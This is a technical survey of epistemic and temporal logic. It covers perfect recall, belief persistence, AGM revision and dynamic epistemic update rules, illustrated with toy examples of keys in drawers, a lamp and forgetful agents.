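Under KD45, this axiom requires that every information set that has occurred in a history the agent considers possible has also occurred in the actual history. Memory of past belief requires the converse. If both axioms are valid, each point has the same earlier information sets as every point in the agent's information set there. Two points where the agent has the same beliefs share an information set, so they also have the same earlier information sets. This is condition (d) with sameness of belief in place of indistinguishability.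 By the equivalence that Halpern and colleagues proved, the two points then have the same sequence of information sets. The two axioms are therefore both valid on exactly the KD45 frames with recall of experience, whether or not the histories have a common beginning.

### Memory of past beliefs in games, and information that never diminishes

In *Memory of past beliefs and actions* (2003), Bonanno studies both kinds of memory through axioms and models, in a basic temporal logic with added beliefs and actions. Bonanno's axiom for memory of past knowledge, Y P K p → K Y P K p, has a direct counterpart for belief:

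Y P B p → B Y P B p

This is a version of P B p → B P B p in which "earlier" excludes the present. It requires the agent to remember its past beliefs, but the agent need not still hold them, so the valve agent satisfies the formula.

For knowledge, excluding the present forces a player to know how many moves there have been, but this does not hold for belief. An agent whose calendar is stuck at time 1, for example, considers only the point (s, 1) possible at every point of every run. Its beliefs never change, so whatever it believed earlier, it would also have believed at (s, 0). At any time after 0, it therefore correctly remembers having had its beliefs before. The axiom is valid on this frame, even though the agent is wrong about the time at almost every point.

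Remembering actions does not raise a similar problem. The belief version of the axiom for actions, P a → B P a, only requires the agent to remember what it did, so later correcting a false belief gives it no reason to give up that memory. If the valve agent shut down a pump because it thought the valve was closed, it can learn that the valve was open and still remember shutting down the pump.

Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, starts from information instead of belief. Werner lists "nondiminishing information" among the conditions on an agent's information, gives axioms for it in a temporal modal logic, and describes information states as knowledge about the world. If such information is always true, standing by it is the same as remembering it. If it may be false, a rule that possibilities once excluded must stay excluded is history consistency,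 which the engineer's correction would violate.

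## Changing a belief while remembering the earlier one

An agent can remember all its past beliefs and still have no rule for what to believe after learning that one of them was wrong. Most theories of belief change start from belief persistence, the principle that an agent keeps its old beliefs unless new information contradicts them. In *The Logic of Belief Persistence*, Battigalli and Bonanno (1997) state a minimal form of this principle as an axiom and examine how it depends on perfect recall.

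### Knowledge and belief with dates

Battigalli and Bonanno's language has separate knowledge and belief operators for each time instead of temporal operators. K₀p means that the agent knows p at time 0, and B₁p means that it believes p at time 1. The simple propositions are dated too, so their truth values never change during a run. For example, the language uses "the lamp is lit at time 1" rather than the tensed proposition "the lamp is lit", which can be true at one moment and false at the next.

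Each state in a model represents a complete run. At every time, the agent has an information set for knowledge and, within it, an information set for belief. Knowledge satisfies S5, belief satisfies KD45, and the agent believes what it knows and knows what it believes. Since each information set belongs to a particular time, the agent always knows what time it is.

In this setting, the axiom for perfect recall is:

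Kₜp → Kₜ₊₁p

If the agent knows a proposition at time t, it still knows it at time t+1. This axiom would be too strict for tensed propositions, since even the logging agent stops knowing that the lamp is lit when the lamp goes dark. But the logging agent never stops knowing that the lamp is lit at time 1, whereas the clock agent no longer knows this by time 2. KT2, K X p → X K p, reduces to this axiom when p and X p always have the same truth value. The axiom corresponds to the condition that the agent's information set for knowledge never gains a state.

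When knowledge operators are dated, an agent no longer loses any knowledge by learning something. In the undated language, the logging agent loses K¬Kp when it sees the flash. In the dated language, it knows ¬K₀p at time 0 and still knows it at time 1.

Battigalli and Bonanno consider two other axioms for perfect recall. One is Kₜp → Kₜ₊₁Kₜp, which requires the agent to remember what it knew. The other is ¬Kₜp → Kₜ₊₁¬Kₜp, which requires it to remember what it did not know. They prove that all three are equivalent:

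1. If the agent does not know p, it knows that it doesn't. If it keeps all its knowledge, it therefore remembers its ignorance.
2. An agent that remembers all its past ignorance can work out what it used to know. If it has no memory of being ignorant of p, it must have known p.
3. If the agent remembers that it knew p, it still knows p, because nobody can know a falsehood.

### Information that fits the old beliefs

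A key is in one of four drawers, and nobody moves it. At time 0 the agent cannot rule out any drawer, but it believes the key is in drawer 1 or 2, so its information set for belief is {1, 2}. At time 1 it learns that the key is in drawer 2 or 3. Only drawer 2 fits both the old belief and the new information, so the agent should now believe the key is there.

The general rule is that if an agent's old information set for belief overlaps its new information set for knowledge, its new information set for belief is the intersection of the two. Bayesian conditioning has the same effect on the states to which an agent gives positive probability. In terms of formulas, if the new knowledge is consistent with the old beliefs, the new beliefs are exactly what follows from the two together.

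Battigalli and Bonanno axiomatize the intersection rule with the formula Bₜp ↔ BₜBₜ₊₁p. The agent believes p now if and only if it believes now that it will believe p next. Each direction of the formula corresponds to half of the rule:

| Half of the rule | Axiom | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Every state that was possible and fits the new information stays possible | BₜBₜ₊₁p → Bₜp | adding beliefs without support |
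| If any such state remains, no other states become possible | Bₜp → BₜBₜ₊₁p | dropping beliefs without need |

An agent that learns nothing and still comes to believe that the key is in drawer 1 has no support for that belief. An agent that learns "2 or 3" and then considers both drawers possible unnecessarily drops its earlier belief that the key was not in drawer 3, since nothing it has learned contradicts that belief.

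The rule is about new knowledge, but the axiom does not have to mention knowledge because new information is always true. If the agent considers a state x possible at time t, and x is the actual state, then the information the agent receives at time t+1 will not exclude x. That information will therefore be consistent with the agent's beliefs at time t, so the intersection rule will apply.

- If the agent believes p now, p is true at all the states it considers possible. At x, these are the only states it could consider possible at time t+1, so it would still believe p.
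- If the agent would believe p at time t+1 in state x, then p is true at x, because x itself would still be possible. If this holds for every x the agent considers possible, it believes p now.

The axiom also implies the rule. The agent has the same new beliefs at all states it cannot tell apart. So if its new information is the same at the actual state as at a state it expected, it believes at the actual state what it would believe at the expected one.

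Together with the axioms for knowledge and belief, the axiom Bₜp ↔ BₜBₜ₊₁p is sound and complete for models that obey the intersection rule. It also implies the same equivalence with any later time in place of t+1, so an agent that believes p expects to believe it forever. A more direct axiom would have to describe the conjunction of everything the agent believes, which is usually infinite and therefore not a formula.

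### A surprise

Now suppose the agent instead learns at time 1 that the key is in drawer 3 or 4. This case needs a separate model, because {2, 3} and {3, 4} partly overlap, which an agent's information sets for knowledge at one time never do. No state fits both the old belief and the new information, so the intersection rule does not apply. The agent's new information set for belief may be {3}, {4} or {3, 4}.

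The agent's memory of its old belief does not depend on this choice. Perfect recall of knowledge guarantees this memory, so B₀p → B₁B₀p is true in every case. Let p be the proposition that the key is in drawer 1 or 2:

| Formula | After learning "2 or 3" | After learning "3 or 4" |
|---|---|---|
| B₀p: it believed p | true | true |
| B₀B₁p: it expected to go on believing p | true | true |
| B₁p: it still believes p | true | false |
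| B₁B₀p: it believes that it believed p | true | true |

After the surprise, the agent no longer believes p but knows that it once did. The two are compatible because ¬p is about the key and B₀p is about the agent at time 0. The agent had expected to go on believing p, and this expectation was false. No agent in these models can expect a surprise, since the true information would fit its beliefs in every state it considers possible.

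If information may be false, so that the truth axiom for information is dropped, Battigalli and Bonanno show that their axiom is stronger than the intersection rule. Suppose an agent is certain that the key is in drawer 1 and that it will soon accept a report placing the key in drawer 2. The report contradicts its present belief, so the intersection rule does not apply. But B₀p → B₀B₁p fails when p is the proposition that the key is in drawer 1.

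### Persistence depends on perfect recall

Battigalli and Bonanno's axiomatization of the intersection rule does not assume perfect recall, but they point out that the rule has no motivation without it. For example, the clock agent lacks perfect recall because it can tell runs r and s apart at time 1 but not at time 2. In run r, it believed at time 1 that it was in r, and nothing it knows at time 2 contradicts this, so under the rule it should still believe that it is in r. Likewise, in run s it should still believe that it is in s. But the agent has the same information in both runs at time 2, so it must have the same beliefs in both and cannot follow the rule.

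For two successive times, Battigalli and Bonanno state that this kind of conflict can arise exactly when the agent lacks perfect recall. If the agent has perfect recall, any initial beliefs can be followed by later beliefs that obey the rule. This is because all states in a new information set for knowledge were already together in an old one, so the agent had the same earlier beliefs at all of them and the rule gives the same result at each. Without perfect recall, some new information set contains two states that the agent could once tell apart. If the agent correctly believed at each of them that it was in that state, the rule requires different later beliefs at the two states.

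However, a forgetful agent can obey the rule if it has suitable initial beliefs. Battigalli and Bonanno give a three-state example that also works with the drawers. At time 0 the agent knows whether the key is in drawer 4. If it isn't, the agent believes that it is in drawer 1 or 2. By time 1 the agent has forgotten this and knows only whether the key is in one of the first two drawers or one of the last two. If it is in one of the last two, the agent believes that it is in drawer 4.

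If the key is in drawer 3, the information at time 1 surprises the agent, so it is free to choose a new belief. If the key is in drawer 4, the agent keeps the belief it had. It therefore obeys the intersection rule in every state. But in state 3 it no longer knows that the key is not in drawer 4. It also wrongly believes that it thought "drawer 4" from the start, because it now considers only state 4 possible, and in that state it would have thought so. Belief persistence allows such hindsight errors, but perfect recall rules them out.

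### Keeping each belief until it is known to be false

A natural way to deal with surprises is to apply persistence to one belief at a time. In 1988 Kraus and Lehmann proposed that a person who believes something will go on believing it until they know that it is false. Battigalli and Bonanno translate this as:

Bₜp → Bₜ₊₁p ∨ Kₜ₊₁¬p

One objection to the rule is that it leads to contradictions, as in the surprise about the drawers. At time 0 the agent believes that the key is not in drawer 3 and that it is not in drawer 4. When it learns "3 or 4", it does not know which of these beliefs is false, so the rule requires it to keep both. But it now also believes "3 or 4", so its beliefs are inconsistent.

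This happens at every surprise that leaves more than one state open. For each of these states, the agent believed that it was not the actual one and does not know that this belief is false, so it must reject them all. Under this rule, the agent's beliefs stay consistent only if each surprise reveals the exact state, as when the agent opens drawer 3 and finds the key. Surprising information often shows that at least one of several beliefs is false without showing which, so the agent needs a way to choose between them.

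### Ranking the possibilities in advance

Friedman and Halpern let the agent make this choice before the surprise. They describe the agent's expectations with a plausibility measure, which assigns a value to each set of runs. The values don't have to be numbers, and some may not be comparable, but a set is always at least as plausible as any of its subsets. The agent believes p if p is more plausible than ¬p. If there is a set of most plausible runs, this means p is true in all of them.

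Probability is a special case of plausibility, but it gives a poor account of belief. If one of three equally likely tickets will win a draw, each ticket has a two-thirds chance of losing. An agent that believed whatever is more probable than not would believe that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose, but not that both will. Friedman and Halpern rule this out with a further condition on any three disjoint sets A, B and C. If A and B together are more plausible than C, and A and C together are more plausible than B, then A alone must be more plausible than B and C together.

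The agent starts with a prior plausibility measure on complete runs. At each later time, it restricts this measure to the runs it cannot rule out. Suppose its prior ranks drawers 1 and 2 as the most plausible locations for the key, followed by drawer 3 and then drawer 4. If it learns that the key is in drawer 3 or 4, it believes that the key is in drawer 3. An agent that had given drawers 3 and 4 probability zero could not condition on this information. A plausibility measure avoids this problem because it can rank possibilities that the agent disbelieves.

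An agent with such a ranking can meet all these requirements at once. Suppose its information set for knowledge never gains a state, and it always believes that the actual state is among the highest-ranked states left in that set. Then it has perfect recall, obeys the intersection rule, remembers its earlier beliefs, and has definite new beliefs after every surprise.

Without a complete ranking, the agent may break the intersection rule. Suppose drawer 1 is more plausible than drawers 3 and 4, and drawer 2 is not comparable with any of the others. At first the agent considers drawers 1 and 2 possible, since no drawer is more plausible than either. Learning "2 or 3" rules out drawer 1, which was the only drawer more plausible than drawer 3. The agent now considers drawers 2 and 3 possible, although combining its old belief with the new information would leave only drawer 2.

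Friedman and Halpern's circuit tester behaves like this if it prefers one set of faulty components to another only when the first is a subset of the second. When a test excludes one of its diagnoses, it may have to consider more complicated ones, even if other old diagnoses still fit. If it instead prefers the set with fewer components, it considers new diagnoses only when a test excludes all its old ones, and it then assumes more faults than before.

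Friedman and Halpern prove that a ranked prior is sufficient for Battigalli and Bonanno's axiom to hold when the agent knows the time and has perfect recall, its prior is the same in all runs, the propositions never change, and only finitely many observations are possible at each step. A ranked prior is not strictly necessary, because the axiom constrains only the sets of runs that formulas can describe.

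### What recall contributes to plausibility models

An agent that has perfect recall and knows the time can revise its beliefs without going back to its prior. It carries its current plausibility measure forward by one moment and discards the runs that its new knowledge rules out. The relative plausibility of the remaining runs stays the same.

A forgetful agent cannot do this, because runs it had discarded may become possible again, and its present measure does not cover them. It can still apply its original prior to what it now knows, but the results may be strange. If the clock agent assumes there was no flash unless it knows otherwise, its prior ranks run s above run r. In run r it therefore gives up its true belief in the flash at time 2, without having learned anything.

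An agent that forgets nothing may still not know the time, so it may consider several points of the same run possible. It is unclear how the agent should divide the run's plausibility among these points, and Friedman and Halpern leave this question open.

Friedman and Halpern also ask whether a fixed prior excludes reasonable ways of changing one's beliefs. A prior implies that a set of runs with the lowest possible plausibility never becomes more plausible. The corresponding axiom has the same form as KT2, with "the agent gives ¬p no plausibility" in place of "the agent knows p". It still allows ordinary corrections, because an agent can disbelieve something without giving it the lowest plausibility. They prove that a prior requires little more than this condition. Any system with synchrony and perfect recall can be embedded in a larger one where the agent's beliefs come from a prior, provided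 that the agent meets the condition and never treats as plausible what it knows to be impossible. The embedding preserves all formulas in which no temporal operator appears inside a knowledge or plausibility operator, including those that compare an agent's beliefs at successive times.

### The AGM postulates in branching time

The best-known theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an operation that turns a set of beliefs and a new formula into a revised set of beliefs. Friedman and Halpern list its eight postulates in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. The revised set must be closed under logical consequence, contain the new formula, be consistent unless the formula is contradictory, and be the same for logically equivalent formulas. If the formula is consistent with the old beliefs, the revised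 set contains exactly what follows from the two together. The last two postulates relate revision by a formula to revision by a more specific one.

AGM theory does not represent time. *Belief revision in a temporal framework* (Bonanno 2006) adds it with a logic of branching time, in which a moment can have several possible next moments. The agent may learn "2 or 3" at one of these and "3 or 4" at another, so both drawer examples fit into one model. Besides a belief operator, the logic has an operator I for information. Ip is true only if p expresses exactly what the agent has just learned.

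Bonanno adds axioms to the logic in stages. These axioms apply only to formulas without modal operators, which describe facts that do not change over time.

| Axioms | Result |
|---|---|
| On learning something it already believes, the agent neither drops nor adds beliefs | Such information changes nothing |
| The same for anything it considers possible, except that it now believes the information and what follows from it | The intersection rule |
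| In addition, it believes any information it receives, and consistent information leaves its beliefs consistent | The first six AGM postulates |
| In addition, its beliefs at different next moments fit together | All eight AGM postulates |

The first six postulates allow any of the three responses to "3 or 4". The last two have an effect when there are more possibilities that would surprise the agent. For example, there might be a fifth drawer, which the agent also considers empty at first. If the agent would believe "drawer 3" after learning "3, 4 or 5", it must also believe "drawer 3" after learning "3 or 4". An agent with a ranking behaves this way. In *Temporal Belief Revision Rationalized by Plausibility Orderings* (2007), Bonanno characterizes the models in which, at each state and time, a single ordering of the states accounts for the agent's beliefs at all the next moments.

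None of these axioms requires the agent to remember anything. The agent with the hindsight error satisfies them all, since it accepts its information, keeps its beliefs consistent and obeys the intersection rule. An agent can also lose earlier information after a second surprise. Suppose it learns "3 or 4" and believes "drawer 3", and then learns "1 or 4". Its latest information contradicts its latest belief, so the postulates allow it to believe "drawer 1". An agent with perfect recall still knows that the key is in drawer 3 or 4, and can conclude that it is in drawer 4.

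Bonanno leaves axioms for memory to later work, though the logic could express one because it has operators for belief and for the previous moment. In a later essay in honour of the logician Andreas Herzig, Bonanno argues that one can read AGM as a theory of supposition, about what an agent would believe if something were true, instead of a theory of actual changes in belief. The lack of memory matters less on this reading, because someone who only supposes that the key is in drawer 3 or 4 has not given up any earlier belief.

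### Correcting a mistake or noticing a change

In the example so far, nobody has moved the key. If somebody may have moved it, an agent that believed the key was in drawer 1 or 2 and now learns that it is in drawer 3 or 4 can conclude either that its earlier belief was wrong or that the key has moved. Theorists call the first response revision and the second update. An agent that updates keeps its belief about where the key was at time 0.

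Friedman and Halpern argue that revision needs static propositions rather than a static world, so they find it misleading to say, as many authors do, that revision is for static worlds and update for changing ones. If somebody moves a block after time 0, "The block is on the table" may become false, but "At time 0 the block is on the table" cannot. Friedman and Halpern represent both operations by conditioning on a prior. Under the prior for revision, the agent fully believes that the propositions do not change. The prior for update favours runs in which unusual events happen as late as possible, so the agent explains an unexpected observation by a recent change.

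Replacing each tensed proposition p with a series of dated ones, "p is true at time m", leaves the agent and its beliefs the same. Its updates, however, now satisfy almost all the requirements for AGM revision, except that the prior may not be a complete ranking. Much of the difference between revision and update therefore lies in how one describes the same process. *AGM Revision of Beliefs about Action and Time*, by van Zee, Doder and colleagues, applies AGM revision directly to beliefs with temporal content, such as the belief that it will rain tomorrow.

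Dates matter for statements about belief too. Some theories treat "given q, p is plausible" as equivalent to "after learning q, the agent will believe p". Friedman and Halpern show that this is correct for an agent with perfect recall if p and q are static facts and q describes exactly what the agent learns, but not if p is about the agent's own beliefs. At time 0 the agent believes "drawer 1 or 2" and knows that it does. Given that the key is in drawer 3 or 4, the agent still finds it plausible that it believes "drawer 1 or 2", because the supposition is about the key, not the agent's current beliefs. Once it learns that the key is in drawer 3 or 4, it no longer has this belief. The statement stays true if it includes a date. Given that the key is in drawer 3 or 4, it is plausible that the agent believes "drawer 1 or 2" at time 0, and after learning that the key is in drawer 3 or 4, an agent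 with perfect recall still believes that it had this belief at time 0.

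## Update rules with full, limited and no memory

The previous sections treated perfect recall as a condition on complete histories. In dynamic epistemic logic, a modeller instead specifies what an agent can distinguish at the start and a rule for updating these distinctions after each event. This rule then determines what the agent remembers.

### Product update

Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced the standard rule, product update, in 1998. It combines an epistemic model with an event model. The epistemic model contains possible worlds and shows which of them the agent cannot distinguish. The event model does the same for the events that may be taking place, and gives each event a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to occur.

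The updated model contains a world (w, e) for every world w and event e such that w satisfies the precondition of e. The agent cannot distinguish (w, e) from (v, f) if and only if it could not distinguish w from v and cannot distinguish e from f. Simple propositions keep their truth values.

In the lamp example, let p again be the proposition that the run contains a flash. The agent initially cannot distinguish world r, where p is true, from world s, where p is false. The first event model contains two events, "lit" with precondition p and "dark" with precondition ¬p. The agent can distinguish them. Every later event model contains only "dark", without a precondition. After two updates, the worlds are (r, lit, dark) and (s, dark, dark). Their last events are the same, but the agent can still distinguish the worlds because it could do so after the first update. Product update therefore yields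 the logging agent without the modeller having to specify a log.

The proof that product update always gives synchronous perfect recall is short:

1. If the agent cannot distinguish (w, e) from (v, f), then by the rule it could not distinguish w from v before the update. This is the one-step condition for perfect recall in synchronous systems.
2. All worlds in a model have gone through the same number of updates, and the agent never considers worlds from other stages possible. It therefore always knows how many events have occurred.

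The rule also gives an axiom for calculating what the agent will know. Let [e]φ mean that φ is true after e if e can occur, and let pre(e) be the precondition of e. Then [e]Kφ is equivalent to:

pre(e) → K[f]φ, for every event f that the agent cannot distinguish from e

The implication from this formula to [e]Kφ is a version of KT2 (K X p → X K p) that names the events. The converse means that the agent learns only from differences it can perceive between events.

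Van Benthem and Liu (2004), in *Diversity of Logical Agents in Games*, stress that principles like KT2 describe special agents and are not laws of logic. For example, someone may know before drinking that they will be boring afterwards, but no longer know it once they have drunk. Van Benthem and Liu also prove a result about plans. If an agent has perfect recall and knows beforehand that a plan will lead to a certain result, it still knows this after carrying out part of the plan, provided the plan's tests concern only what the agent knows.

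### Which histories product update can produce

Repeated updates produce a forest of histories, each consisting of an initial world and the events that have occurred since. A protocol specifies which sequences of events are allowed, since in a conversation, for example, people may not be free to say everything that is true. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues (2008), in *Merging Frameworks for Interaction*, characterize the temporal models that arise in this way. If the protocol is the same in every initial world, they are exactly the models that meet five conditions:

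| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Propositional stability | Simple propositions never change their truth values |
| Synchronicity | Indistinguishable histories have the same length |
| Perfect recall | If the agent cannot distinguish ha from h′b, it cannot distinguish h from h′ |
| Uniform no miracles | If the agent cannot distinguish some history ending in a from some history ending in b, then it cannot distinguish ha from h′b whenever it cannot distinguish h from h′ |
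| Bisimulation invariance | The same events can follow any two histories with the same epistemic structure |

Here ha is the history h followed by the event a. *The Tree of Knowledge in Action* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2006) explains "no miracles" as the idea that the same event cannot erase an agent's uncertainty. This is weaker than the earlier condition of no learning, because the agent can still learn from events it can tell apart, such as a flash and its absence.

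A rule that lets someone make a certain announcement only once can violate bisimulation invariance. If everybody already knows what the speaker will say, the announcement leaves the epistemic structure unchanged, yet it cannot occur again. Bisimulation invariance is unnecessary if the protocol may differ between initial worlds, and the agents may then not know which protocol applies.

Van Benthem and Liu prove an earlier version of the theorem, in which the same event model applies at every step. Their proof shows what each condition contributes. Starting from a forest that meets the conditions, they take its shortest histories as the initial epistemic model. They call two events a and b indistinguishable if the agent cannot distinguish some history ending in a from some history ending in b. Bisimulation invariance guarantees that every event has a precondition, though the formula may have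 to be infinitely long. It remains to show that product update reproduces the original links between histories:

- If the agent cannot distinguish ha from h′b, then perfect recall implies that it cannot distinguish h from h′. It cannot distinguish a from b either, by the definition of the event model. Product update therefore links ha to h′b.
- If product update links ha to h′b, the agent cannot distinguish h from h′, or a from b. By uniform no miracles, it cannot distinguish ha from h′b in the original forest.

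Perfect recall thus ensures that product update creates all the uncertainty in the forest, and uniform no miracles ensures that it creates no more.

### Whether updating implies a clock

Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel argue in *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic* that synchrony comes from the way van Benthem and colleagues translate updates into histories. They are replying to some logicians who concluded from the theorem that dynamic epistemic logic can only describe agents that know the time. Suppose one agent privately learns p, and a second agent is unsure whether this is happening. The second agent may see a conversation without hearing it, or may see nothing. The event model is the same in both cases, but the second agent notices that time is passing only in the first.

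Dégremont and colleagues therefore give a second translation. It starts with the same forest and adds a link between a history and its continuation whenever the agent's information is the same before and after the event. In the lamp example, the agent can no longer distinguish (r, lit) from (r, lit, dark), because it knows p at both and the model contains no proposition about the present state of the lamp.

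This agent has perfect recall even though it does not always know the time. Each new link merges two information sets into one. If the agent went through the same sequence of information sets in two histories, ignoring repetitions, the sequences still match after the merger. The two newly linked histories also have matching sequences, because the last step of the longer one now only repeats an information set. Perfect recall therefore follows from the update rule itself, while synchrony depends on how one reads the rule.

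### Updating beliefs

Product update also applies to belief if the accessibility relations can omit the actual world and the actual event. The agent then considers (v, f) possible at (w, e) only if it considered v possible at w. The rule therefore enforces history consistency, so the valve agent could not accept the engineer's correction.

In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) illustrate the problem with an example in which Alice believes that she locked her office door. Bob tells her that the door was open. The update removes the only world she considered possible, leaving her information set empty, so she now believes both that the door was open and that it was not.

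One solution is to rank the worlds and events by plausibility. A rule called priority update compares events first and uses the old ranking of worlds to break ties. Under this rule, (w, e) is at least as plausible as (v, f) if e is more plausible than f, or if e and f are equally plausible and w was at least as plausible as v. Suppose Alice considers it more plausible that Bob is right than that he is mistaken. The most plausible world is then the one where the door was open and Bob is right, even though she previously considered an open door less plausible.

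Van Benthem and Dégremont, in *Multi-agent belief dynamics*, extend the representation theorem to this rule. Let h ≤ h′ mean that h is at least as plausible as h′. If any two histories are comparable, the models that priority update can generate are those that satisfy propositional stability, synchronicity, bisimulation invariance and two new conditions:

- Preference propagation: if ja ≤ j′b for some histories j and j′, then h ≤ h′ implies ha ≤ h′b.
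- Preference revelation: if jb ≤ j′a for some histories j and j′, then ha ≤ h′b implies h ≤ h′.

Preference propagation and preference revelation replace uniform no miracles and perfect recall. Under preference propagation, an event overrules the old ranking either always or never. Under preference revelation, the agent can recover the old ranking from the new one unless the new events have overruled it. When some histories are not comparable, van Benthem and Dégremont replace preference propagation with a stronger condition. If events a and b sometimes leave ha at least as plausible as h′b and sometimes do not, they must be neutral, which means that the old ranking always determines the new one.

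So the plausibility ranking can lose information. Alice's new ranking of the two remaining histories would be the same if she had always suspected that the door was open. But if her knowledge follows product update while her plausibility ranking follows priority update, she still knows what she used to believe, because she knew her beliefs at the time and has perfect recall of knowledge. For models with both knowledge and plausibility, van Benthem and Dégremont therefore add perfect recall and uniform no miracles to the list of conditions.

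Belardinelli and Zhang argue that priority update still cannot deal with a hedged statement. If Bob says only that the door might have been open, Alice should suspend judgement without forming any new belief about the facts. They prove that plausibility models cannot represent this change in a general way. If the agent believed φ, their own rule adds worlds where φ is false to the agent's information set. Otherwise, it leaves the set unchanged. This rule violates history consistency because worlds the agent had excluded can return.

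### Comparing only recent events

Van Benthem and Liu obtain forgetful agents by dropping part of the rule. A memory-free agent compares only the last events of two histories and ignores even how many events came before them. Van Benthem and Liu also mention "forgetful updaters", such as the clock agent, which compare the last events within a single updated model and so still know the time. Agents that remember the last k events fall between these forgetful agents and full product update.

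The table shows these agents in run r of the lamp example. The last column gives the first time the agent violates P K p → K P p, where p is the proposition that the run contains a flash.

| What the agent compares | What it considers possible at (r, 2) | What it considers possible at (r, 3) | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | (r, 2) | (r, 3) | none |
| The time and the last event | (r, 2), (s, 2) | (r, 3), (s, 3) | time 2 |
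| The last event | r from time 2 on, s from time 1 on | the same | time 2 |
| The last two events | (r, 2) | r from time 3 on, s from time 2 on | time 3 |

Memory-free agents satisfy an axiom of their own. Let ⟨a⟩φ mean that a can occur and φ is true afterwards, and let □φ mean that φ is true at every point of the model. The axiom is:

⟨a⟩Kp → □[a]p

If the agent can know p after the event a, then p is true after every occurrence of a. This axiom corresponds to the condition that the agent cannot distinguish any two points directly after the same event. In the lamp example, the memory-free agent can know p after "lit", because every history where "lit" occurs contains a flash. It can never know p after "dark".

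The axiom for calculating future knowledge changes too. Under product update, the agent knows φ after e if it knew before e that φ would be true after e and after every event it cannot distinguish from e. For a memory-free agent, □ replaces K, so φ must be true after all such events anywhere in the model, regardless of what the agent knew before.

Forgetting also affects which strategies a player can carry out. Van Benthem and Liu describe a game in which a player should choose move d only after seeing the opponent play a twice. A memory-free player cannot follow this strategy because it never knows whether the opponent has played a before. But some good strategies require remembering only the last event. Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's previous move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, beat much more sophisticated strategies in Axelrod's tournaments.

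A language without past-time operators may not distinguish between the agents. Suppose there is one initial world and a single event, which changes nothing and repeats forever. An agent with perfect recall and a memory-free agent then know the same formulas built from K and simple propositions. But the first agent always knows how many events have occurred, while the second knows only whether there has been at least one.

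### Ignoring the past with a reset operator

One can also change which states count when evaluating an agent's knowledge, rather than changing its memory. *A Temporal Epistemic Logic with a Reset Operation* (Lomuscio and Woźna, 2007) adds an operator R to a branching-time logic. Rφ is true at a state if φ is true at that state and at every state reachable from it that the agent cannot distinguish from it. Kφ requires φ to be true at all the states the agent cannot distinguish from the current one, whether or not they are reachable, so Kφ implies Rφ.

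In the example, a sender transmits a series of bits over an unreliable channel. It repeats each bit until it receives an acknowledgement, then resets and sends the next. The sender's local state contains only the current bit and whether the receiver has acknowledged it, while the receiver records all the bits. One would like to say that after the third bit, for example, the sender knows that whenever it receives an acknowledgement, the receiver knows the third bit. This is false with K, because the sender cannot distinguish its present state from one after the first acknowledgement, when the receiver had only one bit. It is true with R, because R excludes earlier states.

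Storing histories in local states makes automatic verification computationally demanding, so Lomuscio and Woźna offer R as an alternative. R works like knowledge for an agent that can distinguish the present state from past states and from states on other branches. The sender stores nothing new, so its ordinary knowledge can still violate all the recall axioms.

However, R can satisfy a recall axiom regardless of what the agent has observed. Suppose the states form a tree, so that each has only one past, and we add the operator P. Then P p → R P p is valid, since whatever has happened before a state has also happened before every state reachable from it. It follows that P R p → R P p is also valid. At (r, 2), the clock agent would "know" in this sense that there had been a flash, but so would an agent that had never looked at the lamp. R gives an agent the entire actual past, whereas an agent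 with perfect recall remembers only what it observed. R is therefore suitable for checking what happens after a known starting point, but not for describing what an agent remembers about how it got there.

### Sensors that change

An agent can also remember everything it has observed while its ability to observe changes, as when a user gains access to hidden data or a sensor fails. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) represents each way of observing by a relation between states the agent cannot tell apart. The operator Δᵒ switches the agent to the way of observing o, and a separate record shows when each switch took place.

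The agent cannot distinguish two histories if they have the same length and, at every time, their states look the same in each way the agent observed them at that time. If the agent switches to a new way of observing at time 2, it therefore sees the state at time 2 in both the old and new ways, and later states only in the new way.

Barrière and colleagues show how this can leak a secret. A system starts in state 0, moves to state 1, 2 or 3, and then to state 4, 5 or 6. The secret is true in state 5. A user with the first level of access sees enough at time 1 to rule out state 3. At time 2, she remembers this, so she can rule out state 6, but she cannot tell state 4 from state 5. If she now switches to the second level, she sees that the system is in state 5 or 6, and since she has already ruled out state 6, she knows it is in state 5. A user who stays at either level throughout never learns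 the secret.

Barrière and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which an observer may lose a sensor but must still always be able to detect a fault. A system can meet this requirement even if it would not do so with the sensor missing from the start, because a reading from before the sensor failed may give the observer the information it needs.

All the recall axioms hold here as long as the record of switches is fixed. If two histories look the same up to time n+1, they also look the same up to time n, whichever sensors the agent used. An agent that loses a sensor gains less new information but keeps what it already had. Under the memory-free rule, it would also lose the information it had already gained from that sensor.

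### Working memory and long-term memory

The agents so far have a single memory store. *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) presents DLEK, a logic whose agents have two. Working memory contains the agent's explicit beliefs, written B, and long-term memory contains its background knowledge, written K. Background knowledge satisfies S5 and is stable, but explicit beliefs need not include what follows from them.

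Four mental operations change the explicit beliefs:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Perceiving φ | adds φ |
| Forgetting φ | removes φ |
| Inferring ψ from φ | adds ψ if the agent believes φ and has background knowledge that φ implies ψ |
| Combining φ and ψ | adds φ ∧ ψ if the agent believes both |

For example, a care robot has background knowledge that a red light means the person needs help. When it sees the red light, it forms the explicit belief that the light is red, but it does not believe that the person needs help until it infers this. If it makes the inference and then forgets that the light was red, it still believes that the person needs help, because forgetting removes only that one fact and not the conclusion drawn from it.

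After the agent forgets a simple fact p, Bp is false, so explicit beliefs do not persist. If DLEK had past-time operators, P B p → B P B p would also fail, because the agent need not explicitly remember that it believed p. Only the last of the three steps in the earlier derivation of this axiom would fail. In DLEK, the agent still has background knowledge of its explicit beliefs, and this knowledge would satisfy P K p → K P p, so the agent would have background knowledge that it once believed p. But Kφ → Bφ is not valid, so this knowledge need not be in working memory.

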